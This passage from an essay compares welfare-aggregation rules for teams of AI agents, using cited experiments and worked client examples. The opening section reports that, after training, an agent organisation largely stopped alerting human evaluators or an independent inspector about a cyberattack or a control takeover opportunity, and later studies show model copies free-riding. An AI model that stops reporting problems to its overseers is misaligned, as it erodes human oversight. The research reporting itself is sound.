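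If survival is worth 1 and death 0, only the sum ranks an outcome with two deaths above one with eight within a single run. As in the earlier choice between fixed and alternating roles, Nash welfare and maximin rank a fair lottery above always sending the same two agents if they are applied to expected returns, while the sum ranks the two options equally.

The model also became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. In one scenario, other agents pressed it to join a cyberattack. It never joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the humans running the evaluation fell from 77% at step 50 to at most 3% from step 150 onwards. In another, agents could take control from a human committee. None did so in 300 runs, but reports to an independent inspector fell from every run at step 50 to at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards. In a third, at least 99% of agents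 refused to sign a false safety report, and reporting to the regulator fell but later recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

None of these results compares the sum with another aggregate, because the study included only organisations trained on total reward. A team trained on a fairer rule might have behaved the same way. The study also had no single agent trained on the same tasks with the same computing power, so some of the changes may come from reinforcement learning in general.

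### Copies with separate scores

Copies of one model don't automatically share an objective. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same language model in versions of Cleanup and Harvest and told each copy that only its own score counted. The copies couldn't communicate. Over five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, they had to discover hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools clean which waste. Eight models played each game with three random seeds.

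To measure how evenly the copies shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number of cleaners, where $s_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the team's cleaning:

$$\text{effective number of cleaners} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The result is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the result is 2.5.

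This number fell over the trials for nearly every model, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had the broadest participation. Uneven cleaning can be a useful division of labour, so the study also compared total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept their cleaning and returns high, which suggests specialisation. Four other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. In one trial, a copy of GPT-6 Luna ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another copy cleared 49 patches of waste and ate no apples.

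Claude Opus 5.5, however, had the highest average return in both games and one of the most even distributions by the Gini index, so its team would probably do well under all three rules. In Cleanup, the returns of GPT-6 Sol's copies were equally even but much lower. Returns were most unequal for the models that earned the least, although the index is less reliable when a team eats few apples.

In Harvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the end of the trial. Claude's copies took much longer to do so than the other teams because they waited for apples to regrow. From the third trial onwards, almost all of them concluded that waiting wasn't worthwhile because the other agents would strip the trees, even though those agents were copies of the same model.

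Claude did worse with four teammates that were each a different model than with copies of itself. In Cleanup, it did a growing share of the cleaning while two teammates almost stopped, and it earned far less. The mixed team still ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. One cooperative agent could therefore keep the total high while earning less itself, and the utilitarian sum doesn't penalise that imbalance.

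These experiments show that sharing a model isn't enough to make agents share work or preserve a common resource. They aren't a controlled comparison with Avalon-M1, because the models, tasks and training all differ.

### Copies that serve different people

Copies may cooperate for reasons that stop applying when their interests diverge. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish concern for the group from cooperation based on shared goals. Only the first should lead an agent to keep cooperating with a copy whose reward is opposed to its own. In a simulation where agents complete tasks to pay for their own upkeep, they found that different models cooperated for different reasons. They warn that reframing the task can dramatically change the models' behaviour.

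If copies have no interests of their own, it doesn't matter which of them gets the dull work. The designer can treat the team's result as a common payoff, and the three rules lead to the same choice. But if each copy works for a different person or organisation, the aggregate still determines how work, risk and resources are divided among those clients.

Suppose three copies look after the computer systems of three clients, and one client has to install each update first. Each client normally gets a return of 10. Going first reduces that return by an average of 6 for client 1 or client 2, but by only 4 for client 3. The table shows how often each client goes first if the rules apply to the clients' expected returns.

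| Rule | Share of updates for clients 1, 2 and 3 | Expected returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 0, 1 | 10, 10, 6 | 26 |
| Nash welfare | 1/18, 1/18, 8/9 | 9.67, 9.67, 6.44 | 25.78 |
| Maximin | 2/7, 2/7, 3/7 | 8.29, 8.29, 8.29 | 24.86 |

Under the sum, client 3 takes all the risk because it loses the least from each update. Nash welfare moves only a ninth of the updates to the other clients, while maximin spreads the expected losses equally.

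Treating the copies equally wouldn't protect client 3. If the copies swapped clients regularly, each copy would have the same average return over time, but client 3 could still be the first to lose out every time. To protect the clients, the designer has to put them on the list instead of the copies.

Listing copies also gives more influence to clients that run more of them. Suppose policies A, B and C set the returns of three clients, and client 3 runs four copies that each report its return, while the other clients run one each. The totals for A, B and C become 24, 29 and 30, so the sum switches from A to C. Nash welfare also switches, from B to C, because client 3's return appears four times in the product. Both changes raise client 3's return to 5. Extra copies have no effect under maximin, since repeating a return doesn't change the minimum.
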